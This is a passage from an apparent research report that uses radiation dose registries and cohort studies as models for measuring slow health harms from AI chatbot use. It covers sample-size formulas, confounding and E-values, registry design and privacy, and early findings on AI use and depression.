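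The difference between workers hired before and after 1958 is harder to explain. Badges improved around that time, and random errors in older readings would make the risk per gray look too small. But there could be other causes, such as the longer time since the earlier workers were exposed. Daniels and colleagues estimated a risk per gray of 0.69 for doses received 10 to 30 years earlier and zero for doses received more than 40 years earlier, although chance could account for that pattern. *Worker studies and their interpretation* (Richardson, Laurier and colleagues, 2025) was still responding to a critic who found such differences between subgroups difficult to interpret.

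The 2015 analysis of the same workers gave a main estimate of 0.47 per gray, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.79, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS*. Ten more years of death records barely changed the estimate but narrowed the interval by about a fifth. For most of the workers, the update required no new badge readings, only another match with the death registers.

### Missed doses and lost years

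Canada's registry recorded any dental worker's badge reading below the detection limit, generally 0.2 mSv, as zero. A worker whose badge absorbed slightly less than that every three months would accumulate almost 0.8 mSv a year, or about 30 mSv over 40 years, and still have a recorded dose of zero. Few workers can have had readings that close to the limit every time. But the average recorded dose after 1970 was only 0.045 mSv a year, so at least three-quarters of the yearly entries must have been zeros, and nobody can now tell which of those zeros were really small doses.

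Gaps in one employer's records probably distorted a 2005 study of 407,391 nuclear workers in 15 countries. The study found a statistically significant rise in cancer deaths with dose, but Canada's risk estimate was seven times the average. Without the Canadian data, the overall estimate fell by 40 per cent and was no longer significant. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Verifying Canadian Nuclear Energy Worker Radiation Risk* (2011) traces the anomaly to 3,088 people who started work at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited between 1956 and 1964. Reviewers found a gap in the company's reporting of zero doses to the registry before 1971, and the Commission considers it very likely that the registry understates these workers' doses. Understated doses inflate the estimated risk per sievert, as with the tuberculosis patients in Nova Scotia.

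That explanation is plausible, but when the Commission published it, nobody had yet recovered the missing doses. The Commission also argued that a true increase was unlikely because these workers died less often than other Canadians. This is weak evidence, since most groups of employed people die less often than the general population.

Collecting doses only when workers leave a job causes a different kind of gap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Disclaimer and Limitations of REIRS Database* explains that the American registry required no reports before 1969, and that from then until 1994 employers had to report a worker's doses only when the worker left. Someone who moved between four power plants would be in the file four times, while someone who stayed at one plant throughout would be missing. In 1994 the regulator asked for the missing records, and most reactor operators supplied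 them, which they could do only because they had kept their own copies.

### Workers are healthier than other people

People who are seriously ill rarely start work at a nuclear plant, and those who become ill often leave. Muirhead, O'Hagan and colleagues (2009), in *Mortality and cancer incidence following occupational radiation exposure*, found that the death rate in the British registry was 81 per cent of the general population's, and the death rate from cancer 84 per cent. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect, and it could hide a real 10 per cent increase in cancer. Researchers cannot simply add a standard correction, because the difference varies. For example, *Protracted exposure to low-dose ionising radiation and cancer incidence*, a study of 75,350 Canadian nuclear plant workers, found more solid cancers than in the general population.

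The usual remedy is to compare workers with each other. In the British registry, workers with higher doses had more cancer than those with lower doses, even though the workers as a group were healthier than average. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues estimated the excess relative risk of dying from any cancer except leukaemia at 0.28 per sievert among 167,003 of these workers (*Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, 2018).

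Comparing workers with each other does not fully remove the bias. Those who stay in a job for 30 years receive the highest total doses, and they stay partly because they are well, so the risk at high doses may look smaller than it is. Haylock and colleagues found that the risk per sievert was about five times as high when they counted only doses below 100 mSv. They suggest that this selection may be part of the reason, although adjusting for length of employment changed little. Korean researchers studied the same bias with a registry of 93,918 medical workers. In *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers*, they used the dates of each person's first and last badge readings to determine who was still employed.

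Something similar probably happens with AI. A person who feels worse after long evenings with a companion chatbot may stop using it, so the people still using it after five years would be those it suits. A registry that records when each person stopped, and ideally why, would let researchers check whether this happens.

### Scans of patients

Patients receive far higher doses from medical scans than dental workers do from their jobs, but no lifetime registry follows most of them. The American College of Radiology has run the best-known American system, the Dose Index Registry, since 2011. It records scans rather than people. For each computed tomography (CT) scan, the hospital's equipment automatically sends the registry the type of examination and standard measures of the scanner's output. One is the average dose the scanner would give a plastic cylinder at the same settings. Another multiplies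 that dose by the length of the body scanned, so 10 milligray over 30 centimetres gives 300 milligray-centimetres. The equipment also sends a dose estimate adjusted for the patient's size.

The hospital removes the patient's name before sending the data, and later gets a report comparing its doses with those of other hospitals. A hospital that uses twice the usual dose for a head scan can find out and change its settings. But if a child has scans at three hospitals, the registry can't connect them. Anthropic's samples of Claude conversations have the same limitation.

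Researchers had to go back to hospital records that identified patients to find out whether CT scans cause cancer. EPI-CT, a European study published in 2023, collected the scan records of 948,174 people scanned before age 22, estimated the dose to each person's bone marrow from the machine settings, and matched the patients with cancer registers in nine countries. The excess relative risk of blood cancers was 1.96 per 100 milligray. Some children may have been scanned because of early symptoms of leukaemia, which would make the scan look like the cause, so the researchers did not count blood cancers in the first two years after a scan.

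Rebecca Smith-Bindman's team reported a similar result in 2025 from 3.7 million children in the United States and Ontario. They used the records of health systems that follow their members, which included children without scans for comparison. The excess relative risk was 2.54 per 100 milligray, and they attributed about a tenth of the 2,961 blood cancers to medical imaging. Both studies depended on identifying the same child in a hospital's files and a cancer register, which nobody could do with the Dose Index Registry.

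### The fields of an AI registry

Parikh and colleagues point out that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes, and they call for AI exposure registries "analogous to pharmacovigilance networks", the systems that collect reports of side effects from medicines. A dose registry is a better model for slow harms because it enrols people while they are well, before anybody suspects the product.

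An AI registry could borrow its structure from Canada's and add safeguards against the faults that researchers found there:

| Field | What it would contain | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | A random code, which a separate office can connect to a national health or social security number | Changes of name, job, device or account |
| Product and model version | The product, the exact model, and settings such as memory or a companion character | Products that change under the same name |
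| Dose measures | Time, active days, share of tasks delegated, and counts of specified replies | Users with equal hours and different exposures |
| Dates | Start and end of each period, first use, and last use | Latency, and people who stop |
| Consent | What the person agreed to, when, and any withdrawal | Later uses that the person did not expect |
| Linked outcomes | Diagnoses, prescriptions, employment and deaths, plus regular tests of mood and skill | Harms that no existing register records |
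| Custodian | The body that holds the data and decides who may use them | Conflicts of interest |

Ben, who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a week about his failing marriage, might have these entries, again with invented numbers:

| Period | Product and version | Minutes | Reassuring replies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Chatbot A, version 5.1 | 7,800 | 2,340 | Complete |
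| April to June 2027 | Chatbot A, version 5.2 | 0 | 0 | Complete, no use |
| July to September 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Missing, new account |

The last column prevents the confusion that affected the Canadian registry. Ben did not use the chatbot in the spring, but in the summer he may have used it as much as ever through an account missing from the registry. If the registry recorded zero for both periods, any harm from his summer use would seem to have occurred without exposure. The registry should also record which version of the counting software produced the 2,340 replies, because a new version might count 3,000 in the same conversations.

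The identity key has to be tied to the person rather than the account. Ben may have one account at work and another at home, and share a third with his daughter. A registry that recorded only account numbers would count him as two or three light users, much as REIRS splits the records of a worker whose number is missing. Even a good key will miss some use because, as Stein and colleagues note, people can run openly available models on their own computers, which leaves no company with a log.

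Measuring outcomes would take more work than in a radiation registry, because no existing register records lost skills. The registry would have to test its members, for example by giving a sample of them the same short unaided task every two years. It should also measure each person's mood, skill and health when they join, since some members, like Ben, will have been distressed before they began using AI.

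A national statistics agency is probably the best custodian, since it already holds identifiable records for research and has no product to defend. The custodian should not be an AI company or an office whose main job is to promote the industry.

### A universal registry or a sentinel group

More than a billion people use AI. A universal registry would in principle cover all of a country's users, including those who would never volunteer, and could detect harms confined to a small minority. It would also be a permanent file on the private habits of most of the population. Many people would reasonably refuse to join, and a breach would affect everyone in the registry.

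The alternative is a sentinel group, a smaller number of people whom researchers observe closely because a harm would probably appear among them first. Radiation registries have always worked this way. The 170,000 current workers in Canada's registry are about 0.4 per cent of the country's population, and the rest do not wear badges. Research on workers still informs the limits that protect everyone.

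People who use AI at work are the easiest sentinel group to enrol. Programmers, translators and customer service staff may use it for hours a day through an employer's account, so one log records most of their AI use at work, and the employer can report it the way nuclear operators report workers' badge readings. AI use also varies within an occupation, so researchers can compare heavier and lighter users who have similar education and pay.

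Such a group would not represent other kinds of use well. It would contain no children and few people too ill to work, and it would mostly miss people's use of chatbots for companionship and late-night conversations about personal problems. A second group should therefore consist of adolescents and of adults who use chatbots for emotional support, along with people of the same ages who seldom use them. Both groups would need members with low exposure. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on platform data to studying smoking with data only from cigarette buyers.

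A sensible arrangement would combine detailed records for these volunteers with simple totals for everyone else. Companies could publish monthly totals of users and hours of use by age group, region and model version. Researchers could then estimate how many people in the country had exposures like those in the sentinel groups.

### Data that already exist

Denmark has come closest to linking individual AI use with official records. Every resident has a personal identification number that appears in health, tax and employment registers. In 2023 and 2024 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to records of jobs and pay. If the answers and the key linking them to identification numbers survive, and the law permits it, researchers could match the same workers with hospital records in 2040.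 The main weakness is the measure of dose, because workers reported their own use and the survey did not measure how many decisions they delegated or record what the chatbot replied.

The European Union's Digital Services Act could supply better data on use. Article 40 entitles approved researchers to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being. The detailed rules for access took effect in October 2025.

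Whether these rules cover a chatbot depends on the product. A chatbot built into a platform that the Act already covers, such as Grok on X, is probably covered too, because the platform has to assess the risks of its own features. A separate chatbot is covered only if the European Commission designates it, however many users it has. The Act's definitions also fit chatbots badly, since an online platform has to spread its users' content to the public, which a private conversation doesn't do. Web search is a more promising basis for designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But if the Commission designates ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that the rules don't cover conversations in which it never searched the web, which are likely to include many of those that matter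 most for depression.

Even full access under Article 40 would give researchers only exposure data. A researcher who obtained Ben's usage data would still need a lawful way to identify him in a health register, which in practice usually means getting his consent. Governments can also demand figures directly. Stein and colleagues mention a 2017 British law that allows the Office for National Statistics to require businesses to provide specified data. The office could use that power to collect the monthly totals, but it was not designed for following individuals.

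### Privacy

A radiation dose reveals little about a person, which may be why fewer than 1 per cent of British workers refused to take part in their dose registry. Ethics boards in France and the United States also let the INWORKS researchers use existing records without asking for consent. A chat history, however, may reveal an affair, an illness or a crime. Workers' acceptance of dose registries therefore does not show that people would accept an AI registry, and an ethics board should not waive consent for the use of chat histories.

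Researchers can avoid collecting the conversations in one place:

1. Ben agrees to take part, and the statistics agency gives him a random code.
2. Software on his device, or at the company, counts the specified replies in his chats and sends only quarterly totals with the code.
3. The agency uses its key to add his diagnoses and employment, then removes his name.
4. Researchers analyse the combined file on the agency's computers and can take away only tables that cover many people.

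The company never learns Ben's diagnosis, and neither the agency nor the researchers read his chats. An unusual combination of job, age and illness can still identify a person without a name. Technical protections like those Brock describes for REIRS would help. The REIRS database has no connection to the internet, and managers review every year who may use it. The law should also bar employers, insurers and the police from using an AI registry, because people who feared such uses would refuse to join or change what they say to the chatbot.

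Limited retention is a harder compromise. REIRS keeps doses permanently and sends copies to the National Archives. An AI registry could do the same with quarterly totals and delete the underlying text after, say, two years, but researchers could then no longer search old chats for newly identified behaviours. The best solution may be to ask a small part of the volunteer panel for permission to keep their full histories, encrypted, for several decades. Volunteers differ from other users, as the companion-app donors did in having lower well-being, so researchers would have to check any new measure from this panel against other evidence.

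### Cost and company secrets

A registry needs funding for decades before it produces its main results. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right. Radiation protection offers a partial answer. Employers provide the badges, but in Canada a licensed dosimetry service measures the dose and a government department keeps the record. AI companies could similarly pay a fee based on their number of users without choosing the researchers or controlling publication. An AI registry would need no badges or postage, and most of the money would go to recruiting members, testing them regularly and keeping in touch when they move.

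Governments might reasonably hesitate to spend this money on a harm that may not exist. But a registry could also detect benefits, such as less depression among moderate users than among similar people who used no AI. Careful measurements that showed no harm would also be useful to companies and regulators.

Companies have legitimate secrets, including which industries are adopting their products and how quickly. Stein and colleagues list this as an obstacle to sharing usage data. A dose registry needs little of this information. It would record that Ben used version 5.1 for 7,800 minutes, but not how the company trained that version or what its business customers pay. The custodian could delay publishing market totals by a year. Under Article 40, a company can already object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to supply suitable data. Complete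 confidentiality would go too far because it would let a company hide harms as well as sales figures.

### What is already disappearing

The British registry could include people who had worked in the 1940s because employers had saved their badge readings for 30 years. The American regulator could fill most of its gap in 1994 for the same reason. Shoe shop customers have no such records, and no later law or research funding could create them.

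ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its earliest regular users have been exposed for four years. Many of their dated chat histories are still in their accounts, but people delete chats and close accounts, and companies retire the models that wrote the replies. Nobody measured these users' mood or skills before they started, and that information is lost. A statistics agency could begin saving the chat histories before anyone agrees on a dose measure or passes a law. It could invite several thousand people to export their histories and deposit them under a random code, with permission to match them to health records later. Developers could also keep the models they retire.

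## How large a study must be and whom to compare

Once researchers can match people's AI use with their later health, they must decide how many people to study and whom to compare. They can calculate the number with a formula. Choosing whom to compare is harder, because heavy AI users differ from other people in ways that affect their health regardless of AI use.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose that an outcome such as depression affects 5 per cent of people a year and that AI use raises this to 5.1 per cent. A researcher compares users with non-users and has n people in each group. The required n follows in five steps:

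1. Chance makes the share of cases in any group vary. If the true risk is p, the standard deviation of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 10,000 people and a risk of 5 per cent, that is 0.22 percentage points.
2. The difference between two groups varies more, because both shares vary. Its standard deviation, or standard error, is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). For two groups of 10,000 it is 0.31 percentage points, three times the difference that the researcher hopes to find.
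3. At the usual 5 per cent level, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. When there is no real effect, chance produces such a difference in one study out of 20.
4. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, only about half of all studies would find it. For 80 per cent of them to find it, the true difference must be 0.842 standard errors larger, or 2.802 in total. The 80 per cent is the study's power.
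5. Setting the difference equal to 2.802 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula:

n = 2.802² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0484) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 753,000

The study therefore needs about 750,000 people per group. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly longer version of the formula, which produces the same answer here. Raising the power from 80 to 90 per cent takes about a million people per group. If a fifth of the participants will probably drop out, the researcher has to recruit about 940,000 per group for 80 per cent power.

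Among a billion users, the same difference amounts to a million extra cases a year. Beyea (2012), in *The scientific jigsaw puzzle*, describes this as a paradox of low-dose radiation, where a risk can be a minor concern for each person and a major one for society. (Some specialists object to multiplying tiny risks by large populations.)

Smaller effects quickly become impractical to study. If AI use raised the risk only to 5.05 per cent, the study would need 3 million people per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. The same rule applies to radiation if risk is proportional to dose. Brenner, Doll and colleagues (2003), in *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation*, calculate that if 500 people are enough to measure the effect of 1,000 mSv, 100 mSv requires 50,000 people and 10 mSv about 5 million.

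### Ways to need fewer people

By the same rule, a larger excess risk can be detected with a smaller study. If the heaviest users had twice the excess risk, 5.2 per cent against 5 per cent, 190,000 people per group would be enough. But the researcher would have to infer the effect on ordinary users from the effect on heavy ones, and nobody yet knows the shape of the dose-response relationship for AI.

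Researchers can also study people who are especially sensitive. Brenner and colleagues cite British children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy between 1958 and 1961. The average dose to the fetus was only about 6 mSv, but these children had about 1.23 times the usual risk of dying from cancer in childhood (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.48). Adolescents might be similarly sensitive to companion chatbots, although that is a guess.

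A researcher can also measure mood on a scale instead of counting diagnoses. If AI made everyone slightly more depressed, just enough to push an extra 0.1 per cent of people over the threshold for a diagnosis, detecting the change by comparing average scores would take about 170,000 people per group, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. This method fails if the harm is confined to a small minority, because their scores would hardly move the average.

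### Why a large study can still be wrong

Company logs and national registers could supply millions of people, so size may not be the main obstacle. Confounding is harder to overcome.

Suppose that chatbots have no effect on depression, but loneliness doubles the risk. If 20 per cent of non-users and 22.4 per cent of users are lonely, then 5 per cent of non-users and 5.1 per cent of users will become depressed. This is the same difference as in the example above, and a study of 100 million people would find it with great confidence.

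A researcher who has measured loneliness can adjust for it. For confounders that nobody has measured, VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose the E-value. It is the weakest association that an unmeasured confounder could have with both the exposure and the outcome and still explain the whole result:

E-value = relative risk + √(relative risk × (relative risk − 1))

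For a relative risk of 1.02, the E-value is 1.02 + √(1.02 × 0.02), or about 1.16. A trait 1.16 times as common among users could account for the result if it raised the risk of depression by the same factor. VanderWeele and Ding think it quite plausible that a much stronger confounder, with associations of 1.4, affected a study of breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia.

The table gives the required study size and the E-value for several relative risks, again assuming that 5 per cent of unexposed people have the outcome. It includes the fluoroscopy patients' relative risk of 1.36 for comparison.

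| Relative risk | Risk among exposed people | People needed per group | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 5.05% | 3,000,000 | 1.11 |
| 1.02 | 5.1% | 753,000 | 1.16 |
| 1.05 | 5.25% | 122,000 | 1.28 |
| 1.36 | 6.8% | 2,700 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 10% | 430 | 3.41 |

The E-value describes a worst case. A confounder of that strength could explain the result but would not necessarily do so, and a rare one would distort it less. The E-value also applies only to confounding that remains after adjustment, so a relative risk of 1.02 would deserve more trust if the study had adjusted for loneliness, income and earlier illness than if it came from raw data. Even with those adjustments, a relative risk of 1.02 from an observational study is weak evidence of harm, however small its p-value.

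### When distress leads to chatbot use

Depression may also be a reason for using a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed American adults with recent suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other serious mental health problems who had turned to chatbots for emotional support. Because the survey recruited only such users, it cannot show how common this use is. But very few such users would be enough to bias a study of small effects.

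Suppose a study compares 750,000 chatbot users with 750,000 non-users, and 37,500 people in each group will become depressed this year whether or not they use a chatbot. If 1 per cent of the future cases among the non-users (375 people) start using a chatbot as their mood worsens, and the researcher counts them as users, the relative risk will be about 1.02.

Researchers can record mood before use begins and ignore any use in the months before a diagnosis, much as the European study of CT scans ignored early blood cancers. But mood may decline for years before a depression diagnosis, so a gap of months may be too short, and a longer one would miss any harm that chatbots cause quickly.

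### How the Life Span Study compares survivors

The atomic bomb survivors give researchers an unusually good comparison because nobody chose their dose. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* (Ozasa, Grant and Kodama, 2018) reports that the planners of the Life Span Study included survivors who had been within 2.5 kilometres of the point beneath either explosion. They added more distant survivors and people who had been outside the cities, and matched both groups by age and sex to those closest to the bombs.

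Distance is a crude measure of dose, since a concrete wall could protect one person while a neighbour stood in the open. Interviewers therefore asked roughly 20,000 of the nearer survivors exactly where they had been, drew the surrounding buildings, and recorded which way each person had been standing or sitting. From the mid-1960s, estimates of individual doses replaced the distance bands. Without shielding, the dose in Hiroshima fell from about 7 gray at 1 kilometre to 13 milligray at 2.5 kilometres, so people from the same city received doses that differed several hundredfold.

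Researchers can now compare cancer rates across the whole range of doses within one population. Of the 86,720 survivors with a known dose, 45 per cent received less than 5 milligray, and about 2,200 received at least 1 gray. Ozasa and colleagues argue that confounding can hardly explain the excess cancers at high doses, because survivors who received at least 1 gray were all in a narrow ring around the centre and probably lived in similar ways.

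The low-dose comparison is weaker because survivors with low doses were spread over a much wider area, where income, smoking and other habits may have varied with distance. French, Cologne and colleagues repeated the analysis with several comparison groups in *Selection of reference groups in the Life Span Study* (2017). The estimated risk ranged from 7.5 per cent below the standard figure to 9.8 per cent above it. The highest estimate came from comparing survivors with people who had been outside the cities, but that model fitted the data less well.

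Changes of this size do not alter the conclusion that high doses cause cancer. They matter more at low doses. Cologne and Preston (2001) warn in *Impact of comparison group on cohort dose response regression* that differences between comparison groups can be as large as the effect of radiation at those doses. Similarly, if an AI study compared users in cities with non-users in the countryside, the differences between city and country people could be as large as the effect of AI.

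The study has also lost contact with only 0.07 per cent of its participants, according to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025). At the end of 2020, 21 per cent were still alive, and two-thirds of those had been 10 or younger when the bombs fell. But the study has no data on deaths before 1950 or new cancers before 1958. An AI study that started in 2027 would similarly miss early harms among people who began using ChatGPT in 2022.

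### Designs for studying AI

No design combines a random dose with decades of follow-up, as the bombs did. The main options for AI compare as follows:

| Design | What it can identify | Latency it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort compared by dose | Whether heavier users fare worse than similar lighter users | Decades |
| Target trial emulation | The effect of starting or stopping, if the records cover the main confounders | As long as the records continue |
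| Randomised reduction or encouragement | The effect of the assigned change in use | Usually weeks to a year or two |
| Staggered release | The effect of earlier access | Weeks or months, until everyone has access |
| Model change | The effect of one version compared with another | Usually months, until the next change |
| Outage or short ban | The effect of suddenly losing access | Hours to weeks |
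| School restriction | The effect of less AI at school, mixed with other new rules | One school year, or longer if extended |

**Cohorts and target trials.** If researchers compare users by dose, they don't need to find people who never use AI, who are becoming rarer and may be unusual in other ways. But this doesn't make heavy and light users alike, because they chose their own dose. In the study of adolescents that Parikh and colleagues sketch, researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. They would still have to separate the effect of the chatbot itself from the effect of losing time for other activities, such as sleeping or seeing friends.

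Researchers could also check whether heavy chatbot users have higher rates of an illness that chatbots can't plausibly cause, as the nuclear worker study did with lung disease. If heavy users do have higher rates, the groups probably differ in ways that the adjustment missed.

Parikh and colleagues also recommend target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the randomised trial they would ideally run and then imitate it with existing records. For example, they might take adults who had no history of depression and had never used a companion chatbot before January 2027. They would then compare those who started that month with similar people who did not, over the next ten years. Starting with new users avoids studying only people who kept using the chatbot because it suited them. But if lonelier people are more likely to start and the records don't include loneliness, the result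 will still be wrong.

Mood also changes during the study. A low mood in March may lead to more chatbot use in April, but it may also result from use in February. If researchers ignore March's mood, it confounds their estimate of the effect of April's use, and if they simply adjust for it, they leave out part of the harm done by February's use. The methods that Parikh and colleagues suggest, such as marginal structural models, address this by giving more weight to people whose use was unexpected given their earlier mood. These methods require repeated measurements of both mood and use.

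Randomly assigning people to groups balances loneliness and every other confounder, measured or not, apart from chance differences. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that the four-week trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects had no group that abstained from chatbots. The trial could therefore compare ways of using a chatbot, such as voice and text, but not use with non-use. A new trial could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to cut their use by half, and check their logs to see whether they did.

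Non-users are harder to assign. A trial can offer them free access and encouragement, but many will decline, and some people in the comparison group will start anyway. If encouragement led 20 per cent of people to take up a chatbot, the difference between the groups in the example would shrink from 0.1 to 0.02 percentage points, and the trial would need about 19 million people per group. Trials are therefore better at detecting changes in scores. If everyone complied, about 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in mood scores.

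*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long trial of a well-being app at several institutions. Researchers could follow participants in such a trial through health registers for decades, but the comparison would weaken as people in both groups went back to using whatever they liked.

**Staggered releases.** Companies sometimes release a product in one country before another. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this gap for a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with access. If petitions became 30 words longer in the United States and 10 words longer in Australia, the tool's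 estimated effect would be 20 words.

This comparison cancels out fixed differences between the countries and anything that affects both equally. It assumes that the countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, as the researchers found they had before the release. The result is the average effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Eleven weeks is long enough to detect a change in writing style but far too short to detect a slow harm. A company that expected such harms could delay a release in some regions by a year or more, though it would lose revenue and customers there would miss any benefits during the delay.

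**Model changes.** If an update halves how often a chatbot flatters its users, researchers can compare users' mood before and after. The comparison would show the combined effect of the change in flattery and every other change in the update, but not whether using a chatbot is better than using none. The comparison is much stronger if the company gives the new version to a random half of users first. Keeping the two groups separate for a year and recording each user's assigned version in a dose registry would amount to a very large randomised trial.

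**Outages and bans.** In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without language models, cites the outage as a moment when dependence on these models became obvious. Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted longer, from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal, where ChatGPT remained available.

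An interruption of a few weeks can reveal skills that people have already lost, because they have to work without AI. A researcher could compare programmers' work during an outage with their work before they first used a chatbot. Part of any decline would reflect the disruption rather than lost skill, so the first hours would be the least informative. An interruption this short cannot show whether AI causes depression years later.

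### The school restrictions of September 2026

The two largest American school districts restricted AI within hours of each other in September 2026. New York City barred nearly 600,000 pupils in preschool through eighth grade from using generative AI in class for the 2026–27 school year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Its high schools may still allow limited use. Los Angeles barred all students from using AI on school devices for the same year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

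Researchers could compare test results before and after September 2026 in these districts and in similar districts without a ban. Any difference would be hard to attribute to AI, because both cities also limited screen time. Taitt's *No AI until high school* reports that New York limits time on individual devices to 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in middle school. Comparing New York's eighth and ninth graders has the same problem, and ninth graders have usually also just changed schools.

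Los Angeles offers a better comparison. LAist reports that before the ban, students aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. Younger children were already excluded, at least officially. If the ban has an effect, results should change more among older students than among younger ones, relative to the same age groups elsewhere. This comparison would separate the ban's effect from the effects of anything that affected all ages equally, but not from those of screen limits that affected older students differently.

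Nobody knows how much the bans reduced exposure. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York's officials switched off the AI features in 38 programs but admitted they had little hard data on how much AI schools had been using. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes such bans as very difficult to carry out because so many digital tools now include AI. Pupils can also use chatbots at home. If a study found that the bans had no effect, the reason might be that AI at school is harmless, or that pupils' total use hardly changed.

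The 600,000 pupils also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They all live in one city, so a teachers' strike or a new reading curriculum would affect most of them at once, and for many purposes New York counts as one observation. Including more districts would help, particularly if their bans started at different times. In Chicago, candidates for the school board are backing a three-year moratorium, which would also allow a longer follow-up. Before the current bans end, the districts could survey pupils about their AI use at home and at school.

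### When non-users are exposed too

All the comparisons so far are between people with more exposure and people with less. Ambient exposure also reaches people who have never opened a chatbot, so there may be nobody who is unexposed to it.

One person's use can also affect others, which epidemiologists call interference. Most standard methods assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's health. But if Ben spends his evenings with a chatbot, his friends see less of him. Parikh and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that learns from one user and then changes what that user's contacts see.

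Suppose that the yearly risk of depression would be 4.8 per cent without AI, and that widespread use raises it to 5 per cent for non-users and 5.1 per cent for users. A study comparing the two groups would find an increase of 0.1 percentage points and miss two-thirds of the harm to users and all of the harm to non-users. Such a comparison can also show a benefit to users when the population is no better off, for example if AI helps users take jobs from non-users.

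To measure such effects, researchers can compare whole schools, companies or towns. They could encourage most students to use AI at some randomly chosen schools and only a few at others, then compare the students they didn't encourage at the two kinds of school. Any difference would be due to other students' use. Such a study must be larger because students at the same school resemble each other. With 500 students per school and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, it needs about six times as many people.

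Regional comparisons can estimate part of the effect of ambient exposure. If hospitals introduce AI triage at different times, researchers can compare patients' outcomes at hospitals that already have it with outcomes at hospitals that don't yet. Parikh and colleagues also suggest comparing countries with different rules. China, for example, requires that people be able to opt out of recommendation systems. These comparisons show the effect of more ambient AI versus less, and they fail when a company updates a model everywhere on the same day.

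That leaves comparisons over time, which existing trends can easily distort. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined whether people asked fewer factual questions on the discussion site Reddit after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The researchers repeated their analysis for 66 placebo dates with no launch. The estimate for the real launch fell within the range of the placebo estimates, so an ordinary fluctuation could have produced it. They also ran the comparison with data from 2024 and 2025, when many more people used ChatGPT, but declined to attribute the result to ChatGPT.

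A before-and-after comparison works best when an effect soon follows a known date. If a harm takes about five years to develop, and people started using AI between 2023 and 2027, the national rate would rise gradually from 2028 to 2032 without an obvious break. Regional data could still help, because the rise should begin earlier in places that adopted AI earlier. To check this, researchers would need to know when AI use began to spread in each region.

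## What studies of AI users have found so far

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so no study of its users could yet have found a harm that takes five years to develop. Researchers have looked for earlier signs of harm, mostly over periods of an hour to a year. Their results suggest that AI can slow learning when it does the learner's work. AI use is also weakly associated with depression and loneliness, possibly because unhappy people turn to chatbots.

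### Depression among frequent users

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 about how often they used AI and how often they had experienced nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Symptom scores range from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Among people who used AI every day, 32.0 per cent scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9 per cent of the others.

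After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and place of residence, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Because this outcome is common, the odds ratio overstates the relative risk, which is about 1.2. That gives an E-value of about 1.7. The researchers could not adjust for a history of mental illness, which could be a confounder of that strength.

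Depression also did not rise steadily with use. People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference between daily and heavier users could easily be due to chance, but if AI caused depression in proportion to use, the heavier users should have scored higher. Personal use was associated with depression, while use for work or school was not. This could mean that emotional conversations with AI do harm, or that depressed people turn to AI for comfort.

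The same team then tried to separate these explanations in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), a target trial emulation. They used three earlier survey waves, from June 2024 to January 2025, to compare people who used AI at least several times a week with everyone else. The frequent users' depression scores ended up 0.18 points lower relative to the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (−0.94 to 0.59). The researchers said earlier findings such as their own "may have arisen from confounding", as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

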